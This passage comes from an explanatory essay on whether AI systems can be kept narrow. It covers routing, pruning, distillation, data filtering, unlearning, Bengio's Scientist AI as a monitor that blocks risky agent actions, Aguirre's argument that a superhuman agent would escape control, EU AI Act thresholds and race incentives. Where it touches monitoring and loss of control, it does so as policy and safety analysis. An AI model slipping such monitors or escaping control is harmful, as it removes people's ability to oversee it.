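In an economy of services, then, a service's label is a poor guide to what it can do. A router that sent every chemistry question to the model with "chemistry" in its name would have got more answers wrong than one that sent them all to the general Llama. Someone has to test each service before adding it, and a collection that grows without testing may get worse. If a general model is as good as the specialists in their own subjects, a company might as well use it for every role, unless the specialists are cheaper to run or have data it lacks.

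The specialists in this comparison were weak, however. They had only 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the "physics" model was an assistant for cosmologists, so many physics questions fell outside its field. Marjanović and colleagues cite the papers that introduced all three specialists as evidence that small specialists can beat large general models on targeted tasks. The models may well be good at the jobs their developers had in mind but poor at exam questions about the wider subject. The pool also contained a much larger science model, Intern-S1, but the study didn't compare it with a general model subject by subject.

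The experiment also leaves out much of what would make a collection useful. The models all answered the same questions, whereas Drexler's services and the agents in a patchwork divide a job between them. None of the models could use tools or look anything up. Marjanović and colleagues deliberately used simple ways of combining models, and they note that other researchers have reported gains. Some of the more successful routers chose between models fine-tuned for clearly different tasks.

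A collection of services has most to gain from those that can do things a general language model can't do by writing text, such as predicting a protein's structure or reading live data from a station's lifts. The study included no such services.

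## Whether developers who want a narrow system can keep it narrow

A developer can keep a program narrow if it only predicts lift breakdowns, by training it only on maintenance records. Keeping a system narrow is harder if it has to read and write ordinary language, because the best language models learn from text on every subject. A developer who wants only part of what such a model can do has to train a new model on narrower data, cut down the general one, or restrict how people use it.

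### Starting with narrow data

Training a model from scratch on its task alone is the surest way to keep out unrelated abilities, because the model has nothing to learn them from. But it may then perform poorly at the task itself, as happened with the networks trained only on the hardest parity problem.

*Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that language models that developers deliberately restrict to one domain can be more precise and reliable than broad ones, partly because a model that learns from everything is bound to make up some answers about obscure topics. But every domain has obscure topics. A model trained only on tax law will have read very little about some rules, so it may still invent answers about them.

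### Distillation and pruning

Distillation and pruning both start from a general model that already works. In distillation, a small student model learns to copy a larger teacher's predictions on narrow data. Training adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_N}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $D_N$ is the narrow data and KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The student learns more from each example this way than from the text alone, because the teacher also shows how likely every other continuation was. However, narrow data doesn't guarantee a narrow student. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, students got better at maths even when all the questions were about programming.

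Pruning removes parts of the general model itself. To decide which parts to remove, Michaud and colleagues gave each part $g$, such as a neuron, the score

$$s_g = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_N}\left[L(\theta) - L(\theta_{-g})\right]\right|$$

where $L(\theta)$ is the network's loss and $L(\theta_{-g})$ is its loss with that part switched off. A low score means that the part hardly matters for the narrow task. They removed the lowest-scoring parts first, then trained what remained on the narrow data to repair the damage.

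The first experiment compared ways to make a small network that recognises only even handwritten digits. Pruning a larger network took fewer examples to reach the required 97% accuracy than distillation or training from scratch, and it also produced the smallest networks that could reliably do the task.

They then tried to make a language model that specialised in Python by pruning Llama-3.2-1B, a general model from Meta with about a billion parameters, and retraining it on Python files. For a given size and amount of Python, this worked much better than training a new model from scratch or distilling one from a larger Llama. The comparison favours pruning because it leaves out the computation Meta had already spent training Llama on an enormous amount of text. That is fair to a developer who can download Llama for free, but it doesn't show that a specialist takes less computation to make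 if the general model has to be trained too.

Choosing carefully which parts of a model to remove made little difference to its loss after retraining. In one test, Michaud and colleagues removed half of the neurons and a fifth of the channels that carry information between layers. After 5,365 steps of retraining, the model was back to its original loss of about 1.3. A model with the same number of parts removed at random had a loss of 1.301 at the same point.

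This suggests that Llama's skill at Python is spread through the network, with no separate set of Python neurons to keep. But it could also mean that the scores were inaccurate. Michaud and colleagues estimated them with a shortcut, because switching off every part in turn would have taken too long. The estimates agreed fairly well with the true effects for neurons (a correlation of 0.80), but hardly at all for the channels between layers (0.05).

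Michaud and colleagues didn't test whether the pruned models had lost their other skills, a gap they acknowledge. The Python model may still have been able to answer some questions about Roman history. The experiment therefore shows how to make a smaller model that is good at Python, but not how to remove its other skills.

They did measure this in small parity networks that had learned two unrelated families of tasks. When they pruned a network to keep one family, part of the other often survived, though this varied from network to network. Better results came from training the network further on the family they wanted while adding a penalty to the loss:

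$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i \in g}\theta_i^2}$$

The penalty adds up the size of every neuron's connections, so training tends to shrink neurons to nothing if the task doesn't need them. Training with the penalty made heavier pruning possible, and no trace of the unwanted family was found afterward. On Llama, the penalty slightly reduced performance, and simple pruning followed by retraining seemed more efficient.

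Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a general model is a large collection of separate skills or whether its abilities all come from one general method of thinking. If the skills are separate, developers should in principle be able to copy out the few they want. If they all come from one method, a narrow system as strong as a general one may be very hard to make, because removing the breadth would also remove the strength.

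### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Filtering removes unwanted subjects from the data before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it to make language models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons but were otherwise normal. They listed technical terms and removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.4% of the main training data. For the last stage of training, they also tried having a small classifier check the flagged documents and let the harmless ones back in. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power they used for training.

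O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data, then tested them with harmless questions about related biology. A model could score 46% on the public version of this test by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also scored each possible answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare them. On this stricter test, the filtered models did about as well as chance, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

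The filtered models could still usually find the answer to a biology question when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing it. Filtering had removed facts but not the general ability to understand new ones. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text, which a model can learn from almost anywhere in its training data.

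Removing whole documents also discards useful text, because a long article may contain only one unwanted paragraph. It can miss unwanted text too. OpenAI's filter left scraps of French in English pages, and these helped GPT-2 learn to translate. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens. They used medicine as the unwanted subject and tried to preserve biology, which is closely related.

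Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. After document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one filtered model, when asked about bone cysts, called them a type of bacteria. The token-filtered model also lost a little ability in biology, but they detected no loss in other subjects.

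Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. This is encouraging for developers who want to leave a subject out, because larger models could have learned more from whatever slipped through. But all these models were far smaller than the leading ones, and Rathi and Radford point out that some text improves an ability without being about it. For example, Anthropic's Opus 5 probably gained its security skills largely from ordinary programming.

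Developers of larger models reveal little about how they filter. O'Brien and colleagues found that several companies mentioned filtering harmful content but gave no precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

### Removing a subject afterwards

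Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge that a model has already acquired. In one widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), developers train the model so that text about the unwanted subject produces meaningless internal activity, while text about other subjects produces the same activity as before. Further training can sometimes restore a removed ability, and it does so much sooner after unlearning than after filtering.

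Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined the two ideas by suppressing a subject during pre-training. They filtered medical documents out of the data, then used some of them after every 50 ordinary training steps for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table compares this with other methods in models of about a billion parameters. The first three columns show how much each method raised the model's loss on the correct answers to test questions, compared with training on unfiltered data. The last shows how much further training it took to restore the model's ability to predict medical text, relative to document filtering, which is set at 1.

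| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 2.2 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 20.4 |

RMU reduced performance in medicine the most, but it also harmed biology the most and added little durability. Suppression reduced performance in medicine nearly as much, with about half the harm to biology. Its durability grew with model size, from about 3 in the smallest model to over 20 in the largest. Glarou and Jaggi tested only medicine, so these results may not apply to a skill such as programming, which draws on less factual knowledge.

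Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, addressed the problem that skills spread through a network. Before training a model on Wikipedia, they reserved a small share of its parameters for biology. Articles about biology could change only those parameters, which were switched off while the model learned from other articles. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

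This method can cope with some labelling mistakes. In a simpler experiment with English and Spanish stories, unlabelled Spanish stories mostly changed the parameters reserved for Spanish anyway, so deleting those parameters removed much of what the model had learned from them. By contrast, whatever a filter misses stays in the model. The Wikipedia model, which had only 254 million parameters, needed about 6% more computing power to learn the other subjects equally well. A developer using this method would also have to decide before training what to remove.

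Other researchers edit a finished model directly. *SCALPEL* (2026) reports attempts to remove 24 abilities, one at a time, from a version of Llama-3.2-1B. Trying to remove translation lowered the model's translation score from 82.5% to 57.5% without lowering its average on other abilities. Dialogue and general writing were harder to separate from the rest, probably because many other tasks depend on them. The model's spatial reasoning improved slightly when the researchers tried to remove it.

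*Anthropic releases Opus 4.7* mentions Anthropic's experiment with reducing the model's security skills, which had a similar aim but took place during training. The model's score on a test of reasoning about documents rose from 57.1% to 80.6%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. Yet thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged its security skills similar to those of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. This is what one would expect if the experiment worked, but Anthropic hasn't released a version trained without it for comparison.

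Even when filtering and unlearning succeed, they produce a general model that lacks some knowledge. A model that knows no medicine can still discuss law, cooking and chess. A developer using these methods to make a narrow system would have to remove nearly every subject but one, and none of these experiments attempted that.

Most companies that want a narrow product can leave the model's abilities alone and train it to refuse requests outside its purpose. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) call this scoping in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, and they made it work in three families of models. Simple fine-tuning worked best when they had varied examples of irrelevant requests to train on. Scoping is enough for an airline that doesn't want its chatbot to write poems, though the model would still be able to write them.

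### Deciding what kind of system to build

Some researchers would rather developers avoid the most dangerous kind of general system. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that the main danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A system that lacks at least one of the three is a tool people can probably control. AlphaFold, for example, is highly capable in one field but neither general nor autonomous. Aguirre thinks such tools could provide most of the benefits people hope for from AI, including new medicines and faster science.

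He proposes strict legal liability for developers of systems that combine all three properties, with lighter rules for the rest. He would also cap the computation used to train any model at about $10^{27}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic a computer performs. His tools need not be narrow. A chatbot that can discuss any subject but never acts on its own could qualify as a tool, much as Karnofsky's tool-AGI would.

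Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, and his colleagues make a related proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would try to understand the world without having goals in it. One part would propose theories that explain the available data $D$, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories:

$$P(a \mid q, D) = \sum_{T} P(a \mid q, T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

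Here $P(a \mid q, D)$ is the probability that $a$ is the right answer to question $q$ given the data $D$, and $P(T \mid D)$ is the probability of theory $T$ given the same data. Suppose the system assigns a probability of 0.7 to a theory under which a drug has a 90% chance of working, and 0.3 to a theory under which it has a 20% chance. The system would then give the drug a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69% chance of working. Nobody could list every possible theory, so a real system would have to approximate the sum.

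Bengio and colleagues want to use the Scientist AI for research and as a guard on other AI systems. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm and block the action if that probability was too high. The proposal aims to avoid agency, but the system would still be extremely general. It would also need safeguards on how people use it. Somebody could repeatedly ask it which action was most likely to achieve a goal and carry out each answer, and the person and the system would together form an agent.

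### How European law decides what is general

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general models, so it has to distinguish those models from narrow ones. Its definition, which Open Future (2025) quotes, covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can do many different tasks well, however its developer sells it. A company therefore can't avoid these duties by selling a general model as an invoice sorter.

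The Act does not define "significant generality", but in July 2025 the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gave a rule of thumb. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general if its developer used more than $10^{23}$ FLOP to train it and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this threshold because it is the typical amount of compute used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large data set. An earlier draft had suggested $10^{22}$, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

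The usual estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The models in *Deep Ignorance* therefore took about

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (5.5 \times 10^{11}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}$$

which is above the draft threshold but below the final one. Their developers tested them on dozens of subjects, from law to physics, so it would be odd to call them narrow. The Commission allows for such cases, since a model below the threshold may still count as general if it can do enough different tasks.

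A model above the threshold may also fall outside the definition. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) gives weather modelling as an example, and the guidelines also list models that only transcribe speech or play chess. A transcription model generates text and may take a lot of computing power to train, but it does one job. These examples are easy to classify, but the guidelines give less help with a model that does 20 related jobs. The guidelines aren't legally binding, although the European Commission will follow them when it applies the Act.

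Most companies that adapt a general model to a narrow task avoid the duties of a model provider, because fine-tuning almost never uses enough computing power to trigger them. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company normally takes on these duties only if modifying the model uses more than a third of the computing power used to train it originally.

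The Act gives developers only a mild reason to keep their systems narrow. Providers of general models must, among other things, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content (PPC Land, 2025). Stricter duties apply to general models that pose "systemic" risks, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses such risks. Aguirre's cap is a hundred times higher, so it would limit the most powerful systems but still allow many general ones.

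### Whether rivals would hold back

The usual objection to voluntary restraint is that customers will go to less cautious rivals. Users often prefer systems that can do more, and Gwern argues that they will prefer agents to tools for similar reasons. The usual reply is that law or an agreement can bind the rivals too.

Suppose two companies each make a profit of 5 if both sell only narrow tools. If only one builds a general agent, it makes 8 and the other makes 1. If both build agents, they compete fiercely and make 3 each. Each company does better by building an agent whatever the other does, so both end up with 3 although both would prefer 5. A fine of 4 for building an agent reverses this incentive. A company that builds one alone now makes 4 instead of 5, and a company whose rival has already built one would lose 1 by doing the same, when it could make 1 by staying narrow.

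The fine works only if somebody can detect violations and collect it. If regulators catch half of the companies that break the rule, the fine has to be above 6. Between countries, no authority can collect fines, so each government has to trust the other to keep its promise. Aguirre proposes monitoring computing power, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of advanced chips that only a few companies can make. He also argues that governments misunderstand the race, since a country that built a superhuman agent first would probably lose control of it. A government that accepted this would have a reason to hold back even if its rival didn't, but one that rejected it might see a treaty as a chance to get ahead in secret.

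Limits on computing power also weaken over time as developers learn to get the same abilities from smaller models. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or start testing what each model can do. To write a rule against generality, they would also have to agree on how many tasks make a model general.
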